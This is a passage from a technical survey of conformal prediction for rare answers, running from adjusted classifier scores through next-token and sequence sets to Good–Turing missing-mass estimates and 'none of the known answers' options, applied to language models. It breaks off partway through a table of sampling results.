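A third approach changes how strict the threshold is for each question. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, point out that softmax probabilities lose information about the overall size of the logits. In one example, the classifier gave its first choice a probability of 1.0 for an easy image and 0.998 for a hard one that it got wrong. A measure based on the logits clearly separated the two, with 32.5 for the easy image and 14.1 for the hard one.

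The measure is the negative of the free energy, a quantity borrowed from physics. For logits f₁ to f_K and a temperature T,

−F(x) = T · log Σ exp(f_k(x)/T)

A high value suggests that the input resembles the training data. The method rescales the scores so that familiar inputs get smaller sets and unfamiliar ones get larger sets. Since the classifier tends to assign lower logits to classes it has seen less often, rare cases should get larger sets on average.

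However, the adjustment is the same for every candidate answer to a given question, so unlike PAS, it can't move a rare answer ahead of a common one. For the two diseases that no symptom distinguishes, every patient has the same free energy, so the adjustment doesn't help the rare disease.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues compared this method with PAS on versions of CIFAR-100 in which the training, calibration and test images were all unevenly divided among classes. The largest class was about 1.6 times the size of the smallest in the mildest version and about 20 times in the most severe. Each cell in the next table gives marginal coverage, macro-coverage and average set size at a 90% target.

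| Score | Mildest imbalance | Most severe imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| LAC | 90%; 90%; 7.1 | 84%; 87%; 24.4 |
| PAS | 90%; 90%; 7.3 | 90%; 90%; 34.2 |
| Energy-based LAC | 90%; 90%; 7.0 | 84%; 87%; 24.1 |

The energy-based sets are smaller than the PAS sets in both versions, but this doesn't show that they are better for rare answers. In the mildest version, the classes are almost equally common, so there is little imbalance to correct, and the average sizes differ by only about as much as they vary between trials. In the most severe version, the energy-based sets miss the coverage target by six points. A fair comparison would require both methods to have the same coverage.

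In the severe case, marginal coverage was only 84%. The standard procedure guarantees 90% when the calibration and test images are exchangeable, and the gap is too large to be chance. Macro-coverage was higher than marginal coverage, so common classes had lower coverage overall than rare ones, the reverse of the usual problem. The calibration and test images may have had different class frequencies. Until someone explains these results, we can't learn much from them about which score is better.

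### Applying these methods to language models

No one appears to have published a test of PAS on a language model. The TACP and energy-based experiments also used only images. The closest work is Vellore and Jha's test of classwise thresholds on text classifiers, which didn't adjust for answer frequencies.

PAS should be easiest to apply when a language model gives a probability to every item on a fixed list, such as diagnosis codes. Even then, we have to decide which frequency to divide by. In the photograph experiments, the classifier was trained on images with the same mix of species as the test set, so the frequencies that shaped its probabilities also described the test cases. A general language model's probabilities are shaped by its training text, where a disease may be much more or less common than it is among a hospital's patients.

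Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of patients, but the model gives it an average probability of 1% because people write about it so often. Dividing the model's probability by 0.1% gives an average adjusted value of 10, so the disease would enter many sets without any particular evidence for it. Dividing by the model's average probability for the disease might work better, but this also needs testing.

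The frequencies of rare answers are also hard to estimate. If an answer is right in one of 1,000 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its frequency is about 0.02% to 0.56%. When the model gives that answer a probability of 1%, its adjusted value could be from about 2 to 56. If the answer never occurs in the data, its observed frequency is zero and can't be divided by, so the user must assume a small positive frequency. As long as the estimates come from data other than the calibration set, poor ones don't invalidate the marginal guarantee, but they can put the wrong rare answers into the sets.

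Sampling makes these errors worse. Suppose a user draws 20 responses, of which 19 give an answer with a frequency of 20% and one gives an answer with a frequency of 0.1%. Dividing each answer's share of the responses by its frequency gives adjusted values of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 and 0.05/0.001 = 50, so a single response puts the rare answer far ahead. An answer that the model never produced has an estimated probability of zero, so its adjusted value is also zero, however rare the answer is.

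Open-ended answers pose a more basic problem. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) notes that earlier methods for a finite number of classes aren't equipped for free text. PAS, mixed thresholds and TACP all require knowing how often each answer is right, but most free-text answers are specific to one question and may never recur. Grouping responses by meaning doesn't solve this, because we still don't know how often an answer is right across questions. The energy-based method doesn't use answer frequencies, but it requires raw logits, which many commercial models don't provide.

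## Rare tokens and unusual sequences in generated text

Although whole free-text answers seldom recur, their tokens do. A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 to 250,000 items, and gives every item a probability at each step. We can therefore build a prediction set for the next token, and chain these sets to form one for a whole sequence. Rare answers are more likely to be missed here than in classification, because a sequence is excluded if any one of its tokens is outside the set for that step.

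### From sets of tokens to sets of sequences

For a next-token set, the question is the text so far, and the right answer is the next token in a reference text. The developer runs the model over reference sentences, records the score of each actual next token, and sets the threshold as usual. The sequence set then contains every sequence in which each token passes the threshold at its own step.

Suppose a model can only generate tokens with a probability of at least 2%, and the reference text reads "The patient has rheumatic chorea". After "has", the model gives "rheumatic" a probability of 1.5%, so "rheumatic" is excluded. The model therefore can't generate the full diagnosis, even though it would have given "chorea" a probability of 60% after "rheumatic".

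Ordinary text generation already uses sets like these, but without calibration. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling adds tokens in order of decreasing probability until their total probability reaches p, which gives an APS set with p as the threshold. Epsilon sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability, which is the LAC rule. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often such rules exclude the token that a human writer chose. They used 5,261 passages of fiction, news and Wikipedia text, and averaged the results over five open models.

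| Rule | Human-chosen tokens excluded | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.8% | 10 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 50 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 |
| Minimum probability 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 |
| Minimum probability 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 |

The middle column is one minus marginal coverage. A minimum probability of 0.0009 excluded the actual next token less often than nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, with sets about half the size. We would expect this, because Sadinle and colleagues showed that LAC gives the smallest sets when the probabilities are accurate.

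In a separate analysis with GPT-2, the excluded tokens were disproportionately content words rather than words like "the" and "of". Garcés Arias and colleagues don't break the results down by word frequency, but most rare words are content words. Excluding a word may do no harm if the set contains another that would work equally well, but it matters more when the writer needed a specific name or technical term.

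### Why models give rare tokens low probabilities

Language models tend to give low probabilities to tokens that are rare overall, even where those tokens fit. In *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026), LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, had an average confidence of 0.68 for tokens that occurred 10 to 100 times in a dataset of reasoning problems, and 0.88 for those that occurred more than 100,000 times. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) finds that all the base models tested also gave whole grammatical sentences lower probabilities when the words were rarer.

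Neither result proves that the models are wrong, since even a perfect model would give rare words lower probabilities on average. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) avoids this problem by testing models on a language whose true probabilities are known. The models underestimated the probability of genuine sequences, especially rare ones. They also overestimated the probability of rare malformed sequences, so enlarging the prediction set may fill it with malformed text before adding the unusual but correct sequence.

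*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) traces part of the problem to how models are trained. At most training steps, a rare token is not the right answer, and the update lowers its logit slightly. When the token does occur, a much larger update raises it. In plain gradient descent, the two kinds of update balance when the token's average probability equals its frequency. But most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each update by a running estimate of the size of recent ones. The estimate is highest just after the token appears, so it shrinks the large upward update, then shrinks the downward updates less and less as the estimate decays.

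For RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam, and a token that appears at long, regular intervals, Kar proves that the ratio of the learned probability to the true frequency approaches

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = (1−β₂)/(qB)

Here q is the token's frequency, B is the number of tokens in a training batch, and β₂ controls how slowly the running estimate fades. The ratio is 77% at κ = 1 and 3% at κ = 10. The shortfall at high κ is even larger in simulations where tokens arrive at random, as they do in text.

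It is unclear how much this matters for large models. With β₂ = 0.95 and 4,096 tokens per batch, κ exceeds 1 for any token rarer than about one in 82,000. But large models usually train on millions of tokens per batch, and at 4 million the cutoff is one in 80 million. Kar's experiments used only artificial data and a small language model.

### The stepwise guarantee decays with length

Suppose each step's set has coverage of at least 1−α among the sequences that survived every earlier step. A sequence of L tokens then has coverage of at least

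(1−α)^L

| Coverage per step | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 82% |

To guarantee 90% for 200 tokens, each step may miss only about one token in 1,900.

Even this guarantee depends on the condition about surviving sequences. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, points out that ordinary marginal guarantees for separate steps can't be multiplied together. Their error levels add up, so the guarantee over L steps is only 1−Lα, which is zero for ten steps at 90% each.

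Both formulas give minimum coverage, and actual coverage is higher when misses fall in the same sequences, which seems to be common. In Li's experiments, language models first classified network traffic and then identified the type of attack. Misses at the two steps had an average correlation of 0.30, apparently because some cases were hard at both.

Misses accumulate in sequences that contain rare tokens. Suppose 1% of tokens are rare, and coverage is 50% for rare tokens and 99.5% for the rest. Overall token coverage is then 99%. If misses are otherwise independent, a 20-token sentence has 90% coverage with no rare tokens, about 45% with one, and about 11% with three, which a medical sentence could easily contain.

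We can avoid the decay by calibrating on whole sequences. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) did this for robots that follow plans written by a language model. They scored each calibration plan by its worst step and set one threshold from those scores. *PASC* (2026) uses the same method for language pipelines with several stages. The method works because every step is below the threshold exactly when the worst step is, so the standard guarantee applies to the whole sequence, whatever its length.

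The sets still have to grow, because the threshold must now admit even the least expected token in 90% of sequences. If three tokens pass at each of 20 steps, the sequence set has about 3.5 billion members. The guarantee is also still marginal, meaning that it holds only on average over all sequences. A sequence's score is that of its least expected token, so the 10% that the set may miss will mostly be sequences that contain an unusual word.

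### Early methods for generated text

In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) checked whether a nucleus set with p = 0.9 contains the next token 90% of the time. They ran OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The models were overconfident, most of all when their predictions seemed most certain. They also put too much probability on a few function words such as "the".

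The correction sorts contexts into ten bins by entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are, and calibrates p separately in each. Neighbouring tokens aren't exchangeable, but the thresholds were similar when the researchers used only one token per sentence. Entropy, like the energy-based scores, depends only on the context, so this method cannot favour a rare token over a common one.

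Conformal prediction sets can grow to include most of the vocabulary. In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) calibrated a 350-million-parameter OPT model on Wikipedia and tested it on web text. With a coverage target of 90%, the sets from conformal nucleus sampling contained the actual next token 99% of the time, but they averaged 90% of the vocabulary. The paper's method computes a threshold at each step from the 100 most similar calibration contexts, giving closer ones more weight. It reached 94% coverage with 17% of the vocabulary, or about 8,500 tokens. Ordinary nucleus sampling reached 89% coverage with 5% of the vocabulary.

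A nearest-neighbour threshold could help with rare tokens if similar contexts in the calibration data also led to unexpected words. Ulmer and colleagues didn't measure this.

Beam search normally keeps a fixed number of the best partial sequences at each step. Dynamic conformal beam search, introduced by Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2024) in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, uses a threshold instead. At each step of calibration, the method drops the worst-scoring share α of the reference sequences, records the cutoff, and calibrates the next step on the remaining sequences. This satisfies the condition for the (1−α)^L guarantee.

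They tested it on sums of two integers, with at most 5 tokens, and on predicting the product of a chemical reaction, with at most 50 tokens.

| Task | Coverage per step | Guaranteed for the sequence | Observed | Average number of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 95% | 77% | 82% | 1.8 |
| Sums | 99% | 95% | 96% | 10.4 |
| Reactions | 99% | 61% | 69% | 4.1 |
| Reactions | 99.5% | 78% | 81% | 47 |

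On the reactions, raising coverage by 11 points required sets more than ten times as large, and many sets had over 100 members. A sequence that fails one threshold is permanently excluded, even if its later tokens are easy to predict. Deutschmann and colleagues report coverage by sequence length but not by token frequency, and they consider the method better suited to tasks with one correct sequence than to ordinary language.

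### CoVeR: separate thresholds by step and token group

CoVeR, a decoding method published in September 2025, is the most direct attempt to keep low-frequency sequences in the set. It adapts clustered conformal prediction to sequences, including the fallback group for tokens with too few cases:

1. At each step, cluster tokens whose scores are distributed similarly.
2. Give every cluster at every step its own threshold.
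3. Search for the combination of thresholds that makes the sets small while covering at least 1−α of the calibration sequences.

The method classifies each missed sequence by the step at which a threshold first cut it and the cluster containing its token at that step. Each missed sequence has exactly one such step and cluster, so the total miss rate is the sum of the first-miss rates over all steps and clusters. The user can therefore allocate the error allowance wherever it removes the most candidates.

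Left alone, the search would spend it on rare tokens. If a cluster occurs at step 7 in only 20 of 10,000 calibration sequences, cutting all 20 lowers sequence coverage by just 0.2 points. CoVeR discourages this with a penalty. Its scores run the other way from the ones used so far, so a higher threshold means a smaller set, and it maximises

Σ [ threshold − λ · miss rate ]

over all steps and clusters. The miss rate is measured within each cluster, so missing all 20 of those cases costs as much as missing every case of a common cluster with the same λ. In this respect the penalty resembles macro-coverage. But it is only a penalty, and the search will still sacrifice a rare cluster if the higher threshold is worth more than λ.

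To find the thresholds, the algorithm first gives the error allowance to a single step and cluster. It then trades small amounts with randomly chosen others and keeps the trades that improve the objective. This avoids trying every combination, but it may not find the best one.

CoVeR comes with a bound on the share of sequences missed:

miss rate ≤ α + Σ p · [ √(2v·log(3/δ)/n) + 3·log(3/δ)/n ] + Σ ε · √(log(2/ζ)/(2n))

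For each step and cluster, n is the number of calibration cases, p is their share of all calibration sequences, ε is the miss rate, and v is the variance of the misses. The small numbers δ and ζ, summed over all steps and clusters, give the chance that the bound fails.

The first term, α, doesn't decay with length, which CoVeR's developers present as an advantage over (1−α)^L, but the other terms add up over every step and cluster, so they grow with length. For example, with 20 steps, five equally common groups of tokens at each step, evenly spread misses, 10,000 calibration sequences, 95% confidence and a 90% target, the bound guarantees only about 46% coverage. With 100,000 sequences, it guarantees about 82%. At 50 steps and 10,000 sequences, the bound on the miss rate exceeds 100%, so it guarantees no coverage. Calibrating on the worst step, as Ren and colleagues do, would guarantee 90%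 coverage in all of these cases, averaged over calibration sets.

The bound is weaker still for rare tokens. In the first of these cases, the term 3·log(3/δ)/n alone is about 28/n. For a cluster with 20 cases, this is 1.4, which is more than 1, so the bound can't rule out that the sets miss the cluster every time. The overall bound is hardly affected, because such a cluster has little weight in it.

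The theorem also assumes that the clustering has separated the tokens correctly, which is hardest for tokens with few scores. Its proof assumes that the developer fixed the thresholds in advance, but the search chooses them using the same calibration sequences. Using fresh sequences would solve that problem but would require more data.

The shortage of data is worse than in ordinary classification because CoVeR counts each token separately at each step. A word that occurs 40 times across 20 positions averages only about two cases per position. If a token needed nine cases to join a cluster, and the developer formed the clusters from 10,000 sequences, the token would have to appear at a given position in roughly one sequence in 1,000. Only about the hundred most common words are that frequent in ordinary English text. Nearly all the vocabulary would fall into the fallback group and share one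 threshold per step, which the search can loosen only for the whole group.

The September 2025 version reports no experiments, and there appear to be no independent tests. We therefore don't know whether the penalty brings back rare sequences in practice, or how large the prediction sets become.

### Shrinking the sets by removing tokens

Other researchers have the opposite complaint, that next-token sets are too large to use. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) applied APS to Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They used it to predict the first token of the answer to a reading-comprehension question. With 3,000 calibration questions, 2,000 test questions and a 90% coverage target, the sets averaged 847 tokens.

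Their remedy, vocabulary-aware conformal prediction, removes tokens before calibration. They first dropped 1,847 control characters, placeholders and similar tokens. They then dropped another 198,432 that never received a probability above 0.00001 in a separate sample of 1,000 questions, which left 55,721 tokens, and sharpened the remaining probabilities with a low temperature.

| Method | Coverage | Average set size |
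|---|---|---|
| APS | 91.2% | 847 |
| Tokens removed | 90.8% | 142 |
| Low temperature only | 76.4% | 3.1 |
| Both | 89.7% | 4.3 |

These figures need replication, because some of them can't be right. Changing the temperature alone shouldn't lower coverage to 76.4% if the threshold is recalibrated afterward. Kotla and Kotla also report that an average of 3,247 tokens per question have a probability above 0.00001, but that all tokens ranked below 1,000th have a combined probability of only 0.031%. On average, at least 2,247 of those 3,247 tokens would rank below 1,000th, and their combined probability would be at least 2.2%.

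The more serious problem for rare answers is that the prediction set can never include a removed token, however likely the context makes it. If the remaining vocabulary contains the correct token in a fraction p of cases, the method guarantees marginal coverage of (1−α)·p. When p is close to 1, average coverage barely changes.

Kotla and Kotla take p to be one because no right answer in their sample was among the removed tokens. This is weak evidence because they used the same 1,000 questions to decide which tokens to remove. They also found none among the target tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia passages, one per passage, which is better evidence but still compatible with a true rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, about 2% of 20-token sentences would contain a removed token. They acknowledge that the filter may remove proper nouns and technical terms, and that code or text in other languages would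 need a different vocabulary.

Coverage was 88.1% when the model gave the right token a probability of 10% or less, and 91.3% when it gave that token more than 50%. The small difference is reassuring about hard questions, but the study doesn't analyse rare tokens separately, so we can't tell how good coverage is for them.

Removing placeholders is harmless because they are never the right answer. For real words, setting a minimum probability is safer than banning them permanently, because a rare word can still be included whenever the context makes it probable enough.

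## When the right answer never appears in the calibration data

A prediction set can't include a word left out of a trimmed vocabulary or a diagnosis missing from the list of candidates. Developers often compile such lists from past records. Even if none of a hospital's 500 labelled records mentions a certain disease, the next patient may have it.

If the disease is on the list, classwise calibration has no scores to set its threshold, so the method includes the disease in every prediction set. If the disease isn't on the list, no threshold can add it. We can still estimate how often the right answer is missing from the list, and warn the user when it may be missing.

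### What an incomplete list costs

In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (October 2025, later revised), Xie, Zhou and colleagues calculate how much coverage can be lost when the list of candidate answers is incomplete. Here μ is the probability that no labelled example has the next right answer. If the candidates are only the labels seen so far, coverage is at least 1−α−μ and at most 1−μ. It also can't be much above 1−α.

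With a 90% target and μ = 8%, coverage is therefore between 82% and about 90%. It is about 90% when the new answers would have failed the threshold even had they been on the list. The predictor then meets its target by covering about 98% of the known answers and none of the new ones. If μ is greater than α, the predictor can't meet its target. In one of the paper's illustrations, half of the next answers are new, so coverage can't exceed 50%.

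"New" here means absent from all the labelled data, including any used for training. With an off-the-shelf language model, the calibration set may be the only labelled data, and the examples below assume it is.

### Estimating the probability of a new answer

The total probability of all the answers that haven't appeared in a sample is called the missing mass. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on estimating it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their estimate is very simple. If M₁ is the number of labels that occur exactly once among n examples, then

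estimated missing mass = M₁/n

Suppose that of ten patients, four have flu, three have asthma, and one each has gout, measles and lupus. If we remove one patient, their diagnosis will be missing from the other nine only if it is gout, measles or lupus. Three of the ten possible removals therefore produce a new diagnosis, so we estimate a 30% chance that the next patient will have a new one. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leave-one-out reasoning gives exactly the Good–Turing estimate.

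Each removal tests a sample of n−1 examples, while we want to know about a sample of n, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. If the examples are independent and p(y) is the probability of label y, then

E[M₁/n] = Σ p(y)·(1−p(y))ⁿ⁻¹

E[missing mass] = Σ p(y)·(1−p(y))ⁿ

In the first line, label y occurs once if one of the n examples has it and the other n−1 don't. In the second, none of the n examples has it. The difference between the two lines is Σ p(y)²·(1−p(y))ⁿ⁻¹, which equals the expected total probability of the labels seen once, divided by n. This bias is at most 1/n, so it shrinks as n grows, and *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) lists that among the estimator's advantages.

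A single sample can still be misleading. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the estimate to analyse how models handle arbitrary facts, gives a bound that holds for any distribution. With probability at least 1−γ, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true missing mass. At 95% confidence, this is 23 percentage points for 500 examples and 2.3 points for 50,000. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. If 40 of 500 examples have a label seen once and another 15 labels occur twice, a common approximation, √(M₁ + 2M₂)/n, where M₂ is the number of labels seen twice, gives a standard error of about 1.7 points around the estimate of 8%.

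The estimate is less reliable when new answers are very rare. If the true value is 0.01%, an estimate of 0.1% is off by only 0.09 percentage points but is ten times too high. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator is guaranteed to get the ratio of estimate to true value right, even with ever more data.

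We can also restrict the estimate to one category. If 15 of the 40 diagnoses seen once are neurological, about 3% of future patients should have a neurological diagnosis that isn't in the calibration data. Feldman and colleagues prove that this works well for a category fixed in advance. It can fail if the analyst picks the category after looking at the data, though the researchers also prove error bounds for when that choice is sufficiently constrained.

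### Testing whether an answer could be new

The missing mass describes the average case, but the predictor has to decide about a particular question. Xie and colleagues turn the decision into a statistical test. The hypothesis is that the right answer is new, and the test produces a p-value, a number that counts as evidence against the hypothesis when it is small:

p_new = (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1)

This is nearly the Good–Turing estimate. The added 1s account for the new question. If its answer hasn't appeared before, that answer is also a label seen once.

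If 40 of 500 calibration labels occur only once, the p-value for a new answer is 41/501, or about 8.2%. We can rule out a new answer at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. We could do so at 5% only if at most 24 labels had occurred once.

The test guarantees that, for any level u,

P(p_new ≤ u and the answer is new) ≤ u

To see why, let S be the number of labels that occur exactly once among the n calibration answers and the new question's answer. Under exchangeability, each of these n+1 answers is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new answer has one of those S labels is S/(n+1). If it does, then S = M₁ + 1, so the p-value is also S/(n+1). When S/(n+1) is small enough for us to rule out a label absent from the calibration data, the chance of being wrong is equally small.

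The guarantee limits how often the answer is new and the test wrongly rules that out. A test can meet this limit and still miss most new answers. At the 10% level, the test in our example rules out a new answer for every question, so it is wrong every time the answer is new. This still meets the guarantee because new answers make up only about 8% of cases.

### Using the question itself

So far the p-value is the same for every question. At the 5% level, the predictor in our example would have to warn of a possible new answer every time, although about 92% of answers are known. We could warn less often by replacing the 41 in the numerator with a random whole number from 1 to 41. This rules out a new answer for 25/41, or 61%, of questions, but it picks those questions at random.

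A better version compares the question with past ones. It needs a familiarity score, which is high when a question resembles those whose answers occurred at least twice. Xie and colleagues train an outlier detector on those questions to produce the score. The p-value becomes

p_new = (1 + number of once-seen cases that look at least as familiar as the new question)/(n + 1)

The once-seen cases are the right comparison because each one's answer appears in none of the other examples. Suppose nine of the 40 look at least as familiar as the new question. The p-value is then 10/501, or 2.0%, and we can rule out a new answer at the 5% level. If 30 of them do, the p-value is 31/501, or 6.2%, and we can't.

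The outlier detector must not be trained on the once-seen cases. Training on them would make them look more familiar than a new question, so the comparison would be unfair. A poor detector doesn't invalidate the test, but it makes the test worse at identifying which questions need a warning.

Another test addresses the opposite hypothesis, that the answer does appear in the calibration data. It combines similar p-values for answers seen once, twice and so on. It can reject the hypothesis only when very rare answers dominate the data, so in most applications it has no effect.

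### Adding a "none of the known answers" option

The prediction set can now include an extra option that stands for every answer not seen so far. Xie and colleagues call it the joker. If the right answer is new, the set counts as correct when it includes this option. The rule is:

1. If the tests rule out a new answer but not a known one, return the usual set of known candidates.
2. If they rule out a known answer but not a new one, return only the extra option.
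3. Otherwise, return the known candidates and the extra option.

The set can fail in three ways, and the user divides the error level α among them.

| Part of α | The failure it allows |
|---|---|
| α_known | The right answer is known, but its score is above the threshold |
| α_new | The right answer is new, but the set doesn't include the extra option |
| α_only | The right answer is known, but the set contains only the extra option |

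Each failure has probability at most its share of α, so the probability that at least one occurs is at most α, and the set has marginal coverage of at least 1−α. This proof requires the user to choose how to divide α before seeing the data.

For a 90% target, the user might split α into 5% for known answers, 5% for new ones and nothing for the last failure. The known candidates must then meet a 95% target, which makes the sets larger. Giving more of α to new answers makes the extra option appear less often but enlarges the sets of known candidates further.

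Xie and colleagues choose the division by cross-validation. They repeatedly hide part of the labelled data, try different divisions, and keep the one that best balances including few known candidates with avoiding unnecessary uses of the extra option. The finite-sample guarantee doesn't cover this step because the choice depends on the data, but coverage stayed close to or above the target in their experiments.

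The revised paper also recovers some of the error allowance that the basic method leaves unused. The predictor can miss a known answer only when the correct answer is a known one, so it can divide α_known by the estimated share of known answers. And because p_new never exceeds (M₁+1)/(n+1), any part of α_new above that value can go to the known answers instead. With this adjustment, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and assumes that new answers are at least as hard to cover as known ones.

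Suppose only 10 of the 500 labels had occurred once. The estimated missing mass would be 11/501, or 2.2%. Starting again from 5% each, the adjustment lowers α_new to 2.2% and raises α_known to 8.0%. p_new can then never exceed α_new, so the extra option never appears and the sets miss every new answer. As with the standard procedure, the sets can still meet the average coverage target because new answers are so rare.

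### Keeping rare known answers in the training data

The same paper also proposes a way to help known answers with very few examples. Developers normally divide labelled data between training and calibration at random. If an answer's only example goes into the calibration set, the model never learns that answer and gives it a very bad score. Enough such scores raise the threshold and make all the prediction sets larger.

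Selective splitting puts every example whose answer appears only once into the training set and divides the rest at random. The calibration set then no longer resembles the questions users will ask, which breaks exchangeability. To correct for this, the method weights each calibration case when it compares scores. The weight depends on how likely the splitting rule would have been to produce the split that results from swapping that case with the new question. With a tenth of the data used for calibration, the weighted cases were as informative as an unweighted set at least 91% as large in every setting tested. With half, this fell to about 50% in the one setting tested.

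Selective splitting preserves the average guarantee but gives no separate guarantee for any rare answer. It also helps only if the developer trains or fine-tunes a model on the labelled data, because a developer who uses a model as it is has no training set to put the rare examples in.

### Results on simulated data and faces

Xie and colleagues first simulated 2,000 labelled examples with an unlimited number of possible labels. In the hardest setting, a third of the next answers were new, so the standard procedure couldn't have exceeded 67% coverage. Their method averaged about 90%, the target. For answers seen once or never, its coverage was 88% to 92%, depending on the size of the calibration set, while the standard procedure's was 33% to 40%. With calibration sets of up to 400 examples, selective splitting kept the average number of known candidates below two, compared with 28 to 113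 for random splitting.

In the simulation, as in the example above, the extra option disappeared when new answers were rare. When 0.6% of answers were new, the method gave nearly the same sets as the standard procedure and missed all the new answers.

The researchers then used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to test whether a classifier could identify people and detect those it hadn't seen before. They sampled 2,000 people, gave the method between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled photographs, and set a coverage target of 80%. The classifier searched for the most similar labelled faces.

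They compared their method with open-set classifiers, which have an "unknown" class that standard conformal prediction can treat as one more label. The next table shows the two strongest of these classifiers and a baseline that gives "unknown" the same Good–Turing probability for every photograph. Each cell lists the average number of known candidates per set, the share of sets that include the extra option, and coverage of new people. Overall coverage was 80% or 81% in every case.

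| Method | 2,000 photographs | 6,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Xie and colleagues | 1.8; 77%; 92% | 1.7; 18%; 55% |
| Outlier detector as "unknown" class | 30.2; 36%; 64% | 6.6; 14%; 60% |
| Distance to nearest face as "unknown" class | 32.6; 45%; 80% | 6.7; 15%; 83% |
| Same "unknown" probability for all | 68.8; 98%; 100% | 2.1; 0%; 0% |

The new method's sets contain far fewer known candidates than the open-set classifier's, partly because of how the researchers counted them. For the classifier, "unknown" means anyone absent from the training photographs, including people who appear only in the calibration set, so the researchers counted all those people whenever a set included "unknown". This is logically correct, but a user would see a much shorter list. The coverage figures for new people aren't strictly comparable either, because the two methods define "new" differently.

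The extra option was often a false alarm, appearing for people the system had already seen. With 2,000 photographs, 33% of the people in the test photographs were new, but the option appeared in 77% of the sets. Based on the figures in the table, about 60% of the sets with the option were false alarms. With 6,000 photographs, only 5% of the people were new, and about 85% of the sets with the option were false alarms.

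Average coverage again hides a difference between groups. With 2,000 photographs, coverage was 92% for new people and 80% overall, which implies about 74% for known people. With 6,000, the difference was reversed, with coverage of 55% for new people and about 81% for known people. With 8,000 or more, new people were so rare that the option never appeared.

### Using the option with a language model

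These experiments used only face images and simulated data, with simple classifiers that compare a case with its nearest neighbours. The researchers didn't test the method on a language model's output. The method should be easiest to try on tasks with recurring answers, such as assigning diagnosis codes, where the outlier detector could take a numerical representation of each clinical note as input.

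The option is most useful when new answers are common. A doctor who sees a set containing "pneumonia" and "none of the known answers" knows that the list may be incomplete. The standard procedure would return only "pneumonia", and its actual coverage could be lower than the stated level. But the option doesn't name the missing disease. If it appears in most sets, as it did with the smaller face dataset, people will probably learn to ignore it.

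On established coding tasks, the option for an unseen code may never appear in a prediction set. Only about 0.1% of the later Portuguese death certificates had a code absent from the main data. At a 90% target, the adjusted method would almost certainly leave the option out of every set and miss all of these certificates.

Free text also makes it harder to count answers correctly, which the method depends on. If "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" each occur once, they should count as one answer seen twice, but a program that compares wording would count them as two answers seen once each and overestimate the missing mass. If every question has its own unique answer, all n labels occur once and the basic p-value is (n+1)/(n+1), or 100%. The test then can't rule out a new answer for any question unless the question's familiarity provides evidence against one. For such questions, *Conformal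 Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates the missing mass among the answers a model generates to a single question.

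## When the model never generates the right answer

For free-text questions, the candidates are usually answers sampled from the model and grouped by meaning, so a prediction set can't contain a right answer that the model didn't generate. The right answer is more likely to be missing when the model gives it a low probability or the user draws few samples.

### How sampling limits coverage

If the model gives the right answer with probability p on each independent draw, then k draws all miss it with probability (1−p)^k.

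| Probability of the right answer per draw | Missed by 20 samples | Missed by 100 samples | Samples needed for a 90% chance of drawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | almost 0% | 11 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 45 |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 114 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 61% | 460 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,302 |

Real question sets mix questions the model can answer with questions it never answers correctly. Suppose a model readily gives the right answer to 80% of questions, gives it with a probability of 2% per sample on another 15%, and never gives it on the last 5%. Then 20 samples miss the right answer on about 15% of questions and 100 samples miss it on about 7%, but taking more samples can't reduce the miss rate below 5%. The first extra samples help most because they find the right answers to the easier questions.

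A developer can measure the failure rate on the calibration questions, whose right answers are known. If 60 of 500 calibration questions have no admissible answer among their samples, the failure rate is about 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 15%. Even a set containing every sampled answer would be wrong about that often, so the developer can't get the error rate much below 12% without changing the model or drawing more samples.

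In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) measured this limit for three small models on six sets of questions, drawing 50 answers per question. For four of the sets, the table shows how often at least one of the 50 answers matched the reference answer.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
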